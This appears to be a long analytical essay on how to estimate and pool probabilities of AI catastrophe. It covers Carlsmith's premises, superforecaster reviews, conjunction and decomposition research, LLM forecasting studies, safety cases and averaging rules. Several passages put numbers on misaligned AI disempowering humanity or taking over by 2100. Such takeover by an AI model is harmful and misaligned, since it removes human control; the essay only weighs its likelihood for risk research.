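Most of the surveys and tournaments above asked for direct estimates. Splitting the question into stages might have produced better answers, as Carlsmith hoped, or lower and worse ones, as Yudkowsky would expect. Nobody can yet check who is right for AI catastrophe. The closest thing to a test is a review of Carlsmith's report in which superforecasters gave probabilities for his six premises and for the whole outcome.

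### Superforecasters on the six premises

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, began the review in 2022. The reviewers, some of whom had expertise in AI, first worked alone, filling in almost the same survey as Carlsmith's earlier reviewers. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the reviewers could challenge each other as a team and other superforecasters could add forecasts. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest answers. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, paid for the project.

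| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Running product of the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | |

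The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, where their medians multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. But their medians for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So they thought dangerous AI systems were quite likely to be feasible and tempting to deploy, but very unlikely to take over.

Carlsmith became somewhat less confident in his own view, but he wrote that the reviewers' arguments hadn't moved him much. He was also reluctant to defer to them on premise 6, because whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% raises the product of the medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

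The stages clearly helped to locate the disagreement, but it is harder to say whether they improved anyone's accuracy. In the last row of the table, the superforecasters' overall median is 1%, about five times the product of their stage medians. One possible explanation is that they set the stage probabilities too low and the overall figure reflects what they really believed.

In an added question, Good Judgment described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked forecasters whether the product of their six values differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith published the question but no tally of the answers. A tally would be weak evidence anyway, since forecasters who have just worked through six premises may anchor on the product when they try to imagine a direct estimate. It would be better to get the direct estimates from different people.

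The ten earlier reviewers' estimates can't settle the question either. Nine of the reviewers gave an overall estimate equal or very close to the product of their stage values, which suggests that they just multiplied those values. Only Kokotajlo gave a clearly separate figure, 65%.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about the risk more directly. They gave a 40% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The comparable figure from the six-premise survey is about 1.3%, which is their overall 1% divided by their 80% for premise 1. The direct estimate is nearly five times as high, but it covers 130 more years, and AGI is a different threshold from Carlsmith's APS systems, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from splitting the question into stages.

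### A gap that is nobody's mistake

The gap between 0.2% and 1% could also appear if every superforecaster multiplied perfectly. Medians don't multiply in the way that one person's probabilities do. Suppose three forecasters each split an outcome into two stages:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2, given stage 1 | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 90% | 18% |
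| Forecaster C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **20%** | **18%** |

Each forecaster's estimates are consistent. The product of the two stage medians is 20% × 20% = 4%, but the median of the three forecasters' products is 18%. Two of the three forecasters think one stage is very likely, but they disagree about which one, so neither stage has a high median.

The difference can also go the other way. For Carlsmith's ten earlier reviewers, the median values for the six premises are 65%, 80%, 57.5%, 64%, 57% and 90%, and

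0.65 × 0.80 × 0.575 × 0.64 × 0.57 × 0.90 ≈ 9.8%

The median of their overall estimates is only 2.75%. Several reviewers had low totals because they each gave one premise a very low probability, but they chose different premises. Wallace doubted that APS systems would be feasible, Thorstad doubted that alignment would be much harder, and the anonymous reviewer doubted that there would be a trillion dollars of damage. Each outlier has little effect on the median for its premise, so the product of the medians is higher than most of the reviewers' own totals.

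Multiplying the median estimates for each stage gives the estimate of an imaginary person who holds the median view at every stage. To find out whether the superforecasters' stage estimates were inconsistent with their overall estimates, we would need to compare the product of each person's stage estimates with that person's direct estimate in the final round. But most of the individual forecasts in the public spreadsheet come from the earlier round, when people were working alone.

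Some of those forecasts also needed interpretation. One superforecaster gave two answers based on two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. The original data listed another as answering 0.01% to several questions, but Carlsmith read that person's review as giving answers like "<.5% or 5%" and "Well below .5%". Such differences matter a lot when a total depends on multiplying small numbers.

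### People overrate conjunctions

Psychologists have compared judgments of whole events with judgments of their parts since the 1970s, mostly on questions unrelated to AI. Their best-known result favours splitting a question into parts.

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) reports that more than 85% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This ranking, an example of the conjunction fallacy, is wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

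Professional forecasters made a similar mistake about world events. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination more convincing even though it was less likely.

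How often people make this error depends on how likely the two events are. Costello and Watts cite experiments in which it occurred up to 85% of the time when one event was unlikely and the other likely, but as little as 10% when both were unlikely. People are therefore most likely to make the error when someone adds a plausible detail to an implausible claim. For example, a reader may find "Companies race to deploy unsafe AI, and the AI disempowers humanity" more likely than "AI disempowers humanity".

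People can overrate a chain even when there is no story. Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between two bets in an experiment published in 1973. They could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

which is slightly worse than even. They seem to have started from the 90% and not come down far enough.

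In these experiments, the direct estimate is too high and multiplying corrects it. This supports using stages, and it means that a direct estimate above the product isn't necessarily the better one. But the marble bet is an especially easy case for multiplication, because the participants knew the chance of every draw and earlier draws didn't affect later ones. With AI, people have to estimate the probability of each stage themselves, and those probabilities depend on what happened in earlier stages.

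### Missing branches and longer lists

The conjunction experiments test how people combine correctly listed stages, but a list can also leave something out. Engineers use a *fault tree* to set out the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each type of failure. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be responsible.

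The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. One group gave the seventh branch 7.8%. Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have risen to 46.8%, the total the first group had given to all four branches. It rose only to 14.0%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

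If a staged estimate leaves out a route to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse, people will probably underestimate how much is missing, and the total will be too low. If it leaves out something else that has to happen for the catastrophe to occur, the total will be too high. In the same way, if Kaufman's list of ways that cryonics could fail omitted a serious obstacle, he would have overestimated his chance of revival.

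Listing more possibilities can also raise the total probability people give them. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) reports that Stanford students, asked about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States, gave "natural causes" an average probability of 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22%, 18% and 33% added up to 73%. The total for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. Tversky and Koehler called this kind of splitting *unpacking*. Naming a possibility reminds people of it and makes it seem more likely.

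Unpacking splits an event into alternatives, any one of which is enough, while a staged estimate splits it into steps that must all happen. So the experiment doesn't directly show that Carlsmith's format raises or lowers an estimate, but it does show how a survey writer could raise or lower the estimate for a stage. People would probably give premise 5 a higher value if the survey listed many ways for AI systems to seize control, and a lower one if it listed many ways for governments and companies to stop them.

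### Pulled towards 50%

None of this directly tests Yudkowsky's claim that people avoid high values. Costello and Watts have a model of probability judgment that produces a similar pattern, though they designed it to explain the conjunction fallacy. In the model, people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit, but they misread each case with some small probability *d*. If the true probability is *P*, their average estimate is

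(1 − 2*d*) × *P* + *d*

This pulls estimates towards 50%. For example, if *d* is 10%, people on average estimate a true probability of 90% as 82%, and a true probability of 10% as 18%. The conjunction fallacy appears because random errors sometimes lead people to rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts.

As a rough illustration, suppose the same formula applies to each conditional probability in a six-stage chain, with separate errors at each stage and *d* at 10%. We can then compare the product of these probabilities with a direct estimate of the overall probability.

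| True probability of each stage | True probability of all six | Average staged estimate | Average direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 30% | 53% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 14% |
| 40% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 10% |

Yudkowsky is right about the first row. Small errors at each stage nearly halve the staged estimate, while the direct estimate is almost exactly right because the true answer is close to 50%. In the second row, the staged estimate is slightly too low, but the direct estimate is three times too high. In the third, the direct estimate is about 25 times too high.

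So if someone's direct estimate is higher than the product of their stage estimates, we can't tell which to trust without knowing whether the outcome is likely, which is usually what people are arguing about. Soares, who thinks catastrophe is likely, has reason to worry about the first row, while someone who thinks it is very unlikely has reason to worry about the last two.

With these settings, though, the model doesn't fit good forecasters. If *d* were 10%, nobody's average estimate could be below 10%, but the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction was 0.38%. Their errors must be much smaller or of a different kind.

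### When decomposition helps

Forecasters generally recommend splitting hard questions into parts. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes choosing how to split a question as a major part of forecasting and claims that doing it well can limit biases. Someone forecasting an election might separately consider a candidate's chance in the primary, the likelihood of a scandal and the state of the economy.

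The classic experiments on decomposition mostly asked for quantities instead of probabilities. For example, someone guessing how many cigarettes a country smokes in a year can estimate the number of smokers and how many cigarettes each one smokes, then multiply the two. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested when this helps, using ten problems and 1,078 estimates from 280 people. Decomposition improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme and very uncertain number. Otherwise it was often less accurate than guessing directly.

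The probability of an AI catastrophe is very uncertain and may be extreme, which seems to favour estimating it in stages, but errors in a chain of high probabilities cancel less easily than errors in quantities. Someone estimating how many cigarettes are smoked may guess too few smokers and too many cigarettes per smoker, so the errors partly offset each other. A probability of 95%, however, can be only five points too low but as many as 95 points too high. A cautious forecaster will also tend to make the same kind of error at every stage.

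### Telling a language model to decompose

Researchers can run this kind of experiment quickly on language models, because a model can answer the same question many times with different instructions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to four models from 2024. The questions, which included whether X would declare bankruptcy and whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea, resolved in December 2024. None of the models had seen the answers in training.

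One prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 others added advice. The table compares the prompts closest to a staged estimate with the plain prompt. A positive change means a worse Brier score.

| Prompt | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45.3% | 13.4 points | |
| Event decomposition | 46.0% | 16.7 points | +0.007 |
| Time decomposition | 43.7% | 16.2 points | −0.008 |
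| Fermi estimate | 45.6% | 17.2 points | +0.008 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

A Fermi estimate reaches an answer through several rough intermediate guesses, and Bayesian reasoning revises a starting probability as evidence comes in. Only the Bayesian prompt had a statistically significant effect, and it made the forecasts worse. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. Event decomposition is unlikely to have a large benefit, since its plausible effects range from an improvement of about 0.004 in Brier score to a worsening of about 0.018.

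A prompt that caused the multiple-stage fallacy should have lowered the average forecast. Event decomposition left the average almost unchanged and moved the forecasts further from 50%. However, many of the questions had no natural chain of steps. One asked whether it would be warmer at a French weather station on 15 December than a week earlier. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model had to estimate six conditional probabilities and multiply them.

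Models have also improved since then. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said they had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the benchmark that supplied these 100 questions (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). However, Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects to comparisons in which people and models didn't answer the same questions under the same conditions. A stronger model might benefit more from careful staging, or might already split a question without being told to.

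*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stricter procedure with newer models. The model first looks for a suitable quantitative method, such as one based on past returns if the question is about a share price. It collects the data the method needs and calculates a starting probability. Then it lists relevant facts that the method left out and gives each one a number by which to multiply the odds.

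For example, suppose the starting probability is 20%, which is odds of 0.25. One fact doubles the odds and another multiplies them by 0.8. The new odds are

0.25 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

which is a probability of 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%. Before multiplying, the model has to check that each fact is new and merge facts that share a cause, so that it doesn't count the same information twice.

Cao and colleagues compared this with an agent that searched the web and then chose a probability in the usual way. They used up to 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the Brier score fell from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, and from 0.127 to 0.092 on a third set. The other two models also improved on all three sets, though in one case only from 0.122 to 0.121.

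This is better evidence for structure than anything in the prompt study, but it doesn't support multiplying stages. Each extra stage in a chain can only lower the final probability or leave it unchanged, while an extra fact in this procedure can raise or lower the odds. The procedure also changed what information the model collected, so splitting the question may not explain all of the improvement. On Polymarket, GPT-5.4's score improved by about 21% on cryptocurrency questions, where price data give a natural starting point, but by less than 1% on sports. There is no comparable method for setting a starting probability for AI catastrophe.

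### Tying a stage to a measurement

Risk researchers have tried to improve the estimates for some stages by linking them to tests of AI systems. Their risk models divide a harm, such as AI-assisted cybercrime, into conditional stages and ask experts about each. In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues linked one stage to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that researchers use to test AI systems. They showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench tasks. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI system could solve, then estimated the chance that an attacker with access to that system would succeed at a particular stage of an attack. The attacker's chance without AI was 25%.

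The answers link a test score to a conditional probability. When a new system solves a harder task, analysts can update that stage with the matching estimate without redoing the whole model. The probability is still expert judgment, even though the test score is measured.

Even this much expert judgment is slow to collect. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants published in 1990 used several hundred experts over several years. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried replacing the experts with language models. They gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds. Each copy wrote an estimate with its reasons, read an anonymous summary of the others' answers, and revised its own.

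Because the true probability that an imagined attacker will succeed is unknown, Lorenz and Fritz tested the simulated panels on the known success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one agent's result, gave the panel the other results and descriptions of the agents, and asked it to predict the hidden result. In these tests, each simulated expert answered only once.

With two leading models from 2025, predicted and actual results correlated at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other results instead gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two benchmarks, so the panels evidently relied on what they knew about the agents.

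The panels' overall correlation of 0.95 or higher on the BountyBench benchmark is inflated, partly because some types of task are much easier than others. Within a single type, the correlation was about 0.71. The panels were also overconfident. The true result fell inside their stated range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Predicting a test result is much easier than predicting harm. A panel can accurately predict how well an agent will do on a set of exercises and still misjudge how criminals would use it or how defenders would react. Lorenz and Fritz also compared the simulated panels with human panels from three studies, and the two kinds agreed on most questions, though both could share the same mistake. They differed most on long-range predictions and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain.

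The most useful result for staged estimates may come from a ransomware study in which simulated panels consistently differed from human experts on one question. Lorenz and Fritz read the written reasons and found that the question didn't make clear what it was conditional on. After they clarified it, the panels gave consistent answers. People who assign probabilities to Carlsmith's premises can misread a condition in the same way, and readers can't tell from a table of those probabilities unless the respondents also write down what they assumed.

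### When every claim has to be true

AI companies face a similar calculation when they argue that a system is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, for a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of a safety case, made up of seven components that all had to hold. They asked how sure a company would have to be of each component in order to be 95% confident in the conclusion.

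If the components are independent, each needs a probability of

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

They also added up the components' chances of being wrong. If each of seven components has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most about 5%, whether or not they are independent. This method therefore gives the same 99.3% confidence for each component. With 95% confidence in each, multiplying would give only about 70% confidence in the conclusion. A case with 50 independent components would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

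Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence, especially for claims about the future. As with Soares's list of requirements for survival, multiplying the probabilities makes safety look unlikely, so a reviewer who is reluctant to assign a claim a probability of 99% will reject almost any long safety case, however good it is.

As in other staged estimates, shared causes could make the probability that all the components are true higher than the product of their separate probabilities. A second, separate argument for the same conclusion could also raise confidence. If a component turns out to be false, the company loses its argument for safety, but the system may still be safe, so a 30% chance that the argument fails does not mean a 30% chance of harm.

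Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, but they thought trying to do so improved the safety case because it made people look for weak points in the case. Companies may be able to use stages for the same purpose, even if they shouldn't trust the probability they get by multiplying the stages together.

### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test whether stages make probability estimates more accurate by randomly assigning forecasters to two groups and giving both the same questions. One group would estimate the probability of each outcome directly. The other would estimate the conditional probability of each stage, and the researchers would multiply those estimates. The researchers could score both groups once the outcomes were known.

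The questions would need real stages, which many in the language-model study lacked. Suitable outcomes might include a bill passing two chambers and becoming law by a certain date, or a drug completing two trials and gaining approval. Some outcomes should be likely and others very unlikely, because under the noise model each method might be more accurate on a different kind of question.

Researchers would have to compare both groups' average estimates with how often the events happened. A difference between the averages wouldn't show which group was more accurate, since the conjunction experiments show that direct estimates can be too high. For example, if the staged estimates averaged 5% and the events happened 10% of the time, about 200 independent questions would usually be enough to show that the staged estimates were too low.

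The same trial could test why the estimates were too low. Suppose a forecaster says in January that a bill has a 60% chance of passing the second chamber if it passes the first. If it does pass the first, the forecaster can give a fresh estimate before the second vote. Researchers can then compare both kinds of estimate, across many such bills, with how often the bills pass the second chamber. If the earlier estimates are regularly too low and the fresh ones are accurate, forecasters probably didn't imagine the first success fully enough in advance, as Yudkowsky claims. If the fresh estimates are also too low, a reluctance to give high values would be a better explanation.

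A randomised trial of this size is realistic. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how Tetlock's research team recruited thousands of volunteers and ran a randomised trial of an hour-long training module. The harder problem is that forecasters might do well with stages in lawmaking or drug approval, where they can look up past cases, but badly with stages in AI development.

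Researchers could run one part of the experiment on AI risk itself without waiting for any outcome. They could randomly assign experts to Carlsmith's six premises or his three-premise version, after making sure that both describe the same event. The average overall probabilities should be about the same. If a large group gave lower probabilities with six premises, as Soares did when he tried both versions on himself, the number of stages would be affecting the answer. Researchers would still need resolved questions to learn which version tends to be closer to the truth.

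## How to combine uncertain stages and conflicting forecasters

People often need to average several probability estimates, whether or not they split the risk into stages. A forecaster may be unsure whether to give a stage 10% or 60%, and a group's estimates of the total risk may range from 0.1% to 80%. The same formulas work in both cases, but the weights mean different things. A single forecaster's weights are their credences in the possible values, while a group's weights express how far to trust each member.

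### Borrowing a method from astronomy

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The factors in the Drake equation are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. People usually enter one best guess for each factor. Many of them get a large N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why, if N is large, we see no one.

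*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single guess for each uncertain factor. In its simplest example, nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1 and the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when the paper drew each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The average was still 100, but galaxies with many civilisations accounted for most of it. In half of the draws, the expected number was below about 9.

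They then sampled published estimates in the same way, picking one at random for each factor, multiplying them, and repeating this many times. The median N was 100 and the mean was 53 million, but 30% of the results were below 1. Someone who takes these estimates seriously therefore shouldn't be greatly surprised that we see no sign of other civilizations.

The 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* applies this method to AI. A health economist who posts as Froolow wrote it and entered it in a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund estimated a 15% chance that AGI, if built, would cause a catastrophe, and said that an estimate of 3%, for example, would drastically change its plans.

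Froolow surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Alexander's blog, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The six questions were adapted from Carlsmith's premises and assumed that AGI had been invented. One new stage excluded cases where people deliberately tell the AGI to do something catastrophic. In each of 5,000 runs, a spreadsheet picked one person's answer at random for each question, then multiplied the six answers.

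About 51% of the products were below 3%, so Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. The headline estimate of 1.6% is the *geometric mean of the odds*. Calculating it means converting each of *n* probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the *n*th root and converting the result back to a probability.

The results are low because high answers can't cancel out low ones. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% wouldn't raise the product.

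### Why one catastrophe is like one star

The sampling makes a large difference to the Fermi paradox because an empty galaxy requires 100 billion stars to fail to produce a civilisation, and all of those failures depend on the same unknown factors. For a single star, the chance of a civilisation is one in a billion whether or not the factors are uncertain. An AI catastrophe is also a single event, so if the uncertainties about its stages are independent, they widen the range of possible risks, but the overall probability is still the product of the average stage values.

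For two stages with uncertain values X and Y, the general rule is

mean of (X × Y) = mean of X × mean of Y + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive if the two values tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Suppose a forecaster thinks each stage's value is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, so that each averages 50%. If the two are unrelated, the mean product is 25%. If they are always both high or both low, it is half of 81% plus half of 1%, or 41%. If one is always high when the other is low, it is 9%. Only in the unrelated case does multiplying the averages give the right answer. (With three or more stages, full independence is enough to guarantee it.)

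Froolow's survey shows the effect in real answers. Picking each answer from a different person breaks any link between one person's answers, so the answers of a respondent who was pessimistic throughout are scattered across thousands of runs. The table compares the figures in the essay with several others that Froolow gave in replies to readers.

| How to combine the 42 people's answers | Result |
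|---|---|
| Multiply the arithmetic mean for each stage | 9.7% |
| Shuffle the answers, then take the arithmetic mean of the products | 9.65% |
| Shuffle, then take the median | just under 3% |
| Shuffle, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |
| Keep each person's answers together, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Keep them together, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |

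The first two rows agree, as they should once shuffling has made the stages independent. Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean, mostly because people who gave high answers at one stage tended to give them at others, though missing answers also affect the comparison slightly. Froolow admitted that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" but thought the correlations in the survey too weak to overturn the conclusion. Whether shuffling is a mistake depends on why the answers are correlated. Shuffling removes some noise if pessimists simply choose high numbers everywhere, but it discards part of what they believe if they think one fact about AI makes several stages likely, as with the candidate whose chances all depended on his skill.

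The essay contrasts its 1.6% with 18.7%, the product of the average answers to the six questions. This overstates the effect of uncertainty, because those averages were geometric means of odds. With arithmetic means, the product is 9.7%, and sampling does not change it. The 18.7% also makes the respondents look more consistent than they were. When they were asked directly for the risk, the geometric mean of their answers was 23.2%. That is close to 18.7%, but ten times the 2.3% geometric mean of the products of each respondent's six answers.

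### Which average to act on

The main objection to the 1.6% is that it isn't the probability of a catastrophe, even if we accept everything else in the simulation. If *w* is the probability of each possible world and *p* is the risk in that world, the overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

which is an arithmetic mean. In about 5% of Froolow's simulated worlds, the risk is at least 50%. Those worlds alone contribute 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5%, which is already more than the headline figure for all of them together.

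The same holds for decisions, since a dangerous world adds to the expected loss in proportion to its risk. Suppose a safety programme would remove the risk entirely and is worth its cost if the risk is above 5%. A government should pay for it if the risk is 9.65% but not if it is 1.6%. A reader who worked for the FTX Foundation made this objection and noted that 9.65% was roughly outside the range for which the contest offered prizes.

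Froolow replied that the choice of average was a side issue and expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean. Froolow's main point was that any single number hides the fact that the risk is probably either very low or very high. Froolow compared this to having bought a house in an area where one bad electrician did some of the wiring. If he wired the house, it has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and otherwise about 1%. The buyer should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell, but couldn't tell this from the average risk alone.

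This is a good argument for research into which kind of world we live in, but it doesn't justify the 1.6%. It also assumes that the spread in the simulation corresponds to something we could discover, like the electrician's name. Suppose one respondent thinks our survival is a matter of pure luck, with a 50% chance either way, and another thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. Both answer 50%, and the simulation treats them identically, though only the second believes in safe and dangerous worlds. The 51% is therefore a share of shuffled questionnaires. Reading it as the chance that we live in a low-risk world assumes that disagreement between people reflects uncertainty about the world, which the survey can't show.

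### Pooling people who disagree

A group's disagreement doesn't come with ready-made weights, so the case for the arithmetic mean is weaker there. Suppose five forecasters put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. Their odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 4, which multiply to 5.3 × 10⁻⁷. The fifth root is 0.0556, and

0.0556 / 1.0556 ≈ 5.3%

The table compares this with the arithmetic mean and the median, and shows what happens if one of the extreme forecasters becomes more extreme.

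| Rule | Original five | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 80% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 21.2% | 21.2% | 25.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.3% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

The arithmetic mean is exactly right if one forecaster has the correct probability, the others add nothing, and you have no idea which forecaster is correct. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it as a better rule of thumb than the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds. One argument is that the geometric mean can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the arithmetic mean gives each one-third. A single unreliable source can also drag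 the geometric mean almost to zero, but it can't move the arithmetic mean very far.

Supporters of the geometric mean reply that the arithmetic mean ignores strong evidence against an event. If nine people give a lottery ticket a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and one gives it 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. But the person who disagrees is sometimes the only one who checked. Nine people might give a tiny chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence, based on the sequence's length, while the tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every variant of the Covid virus.

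The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether you pool forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 50%, and then both see evidence that doubles their odds. Their geometric mean rises from 25% to 40% in either order. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, pooling first gives 46% and updating first gives 42%. This advantage matters only if the forecasters agree on how strong the evidence is, which people who disagree about AI often don't.

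The median is the safest choice if some answers may be typing errors or jokes. But it ignores how far the other forecasts are from it. In the table, the median would still be 5% if the two highest forecasts were both 6%.

None of these rules can produce an answer outside the range of the forecasts, though the right answer sometimes lies outside it. Suppose two experts with separate evidence both arrive at 25%. If they both started from 50%, each found evidence that cut the odds to a third, and someone with both pieces of evidence should estimate 10%. If they both started from 10%, each found evidence that tripled the odds, and the combined estimate should be 50%. If they had instead relied on the same report, the combined estimate should be 25%. Anyone who pools forecasts of AI risk has to guess how much of the evidence is shared.

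### What resolved questions can and can't settle

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared rules for pooling forecasts, using about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the arithmetic mean or the median. Scores improved further when they *extremised* the pooled forecast, raising its odds to a power above 1 to move it away from 50%. Extremising makes sense if each forecaster has a different piece of the evidence and is too cautious.

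A later test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus gave a similar ranking of the three simple rules. With more weight on recent forecasts, the Brier scores were 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Without that weighting, they were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores more than changing the rule did. Extremising with a power of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score but clearly worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

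A rule can also score best in such a test because it offsets a bias in the crowd. The geometric mean of the probabilities is always lower than the probability implied by the geometric mean of the odds, unless everyone agrees. It scored best of the simple rules on Metaculus, apparently because users there tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve yes. When another analyst applied the rule to the probabilities of "no" on about 860 resolved questions and converted the results back, it did clearly worse.

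These results are a reasonable guide for ordinary questions, where the choice of rule rarely matters much. If the forecasts are all between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by no more than three percentage points. For rare events, the two can differ by a large factor. Forecasts of 10% and 0.01% have an arithmetic mean of 5% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 0.33%, which makes a fifteenfold difference in expected loss. The Metaculus test only covered forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it doesn't show how to treat a forecast of 0.01%.

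Extremising is even riskier. Raising the odds to the power of 2.5 would turn the five forecasters' combined estimate of 5.3% into 0.07%. That might be justified if each forecaster had separate evidence, but people who forecast AI catastrophe tend to read the same few reports.

### The Samotsvety estimates

Samotsvety is a forecasting group whose founders include Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers. It recruited most of its members for their records on public forecasting sites. In 2022, eleven of them answered questions about AI, some at the request of the FTX Foundation. For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine. The ranges in the table include the forecasts he dropped.

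| Question | All eleven | Five with weaker ties to effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI arrives within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

The five members in the third column hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. Like the other members, they mostly expected AGI this century, but they were much less worried about its consequences.

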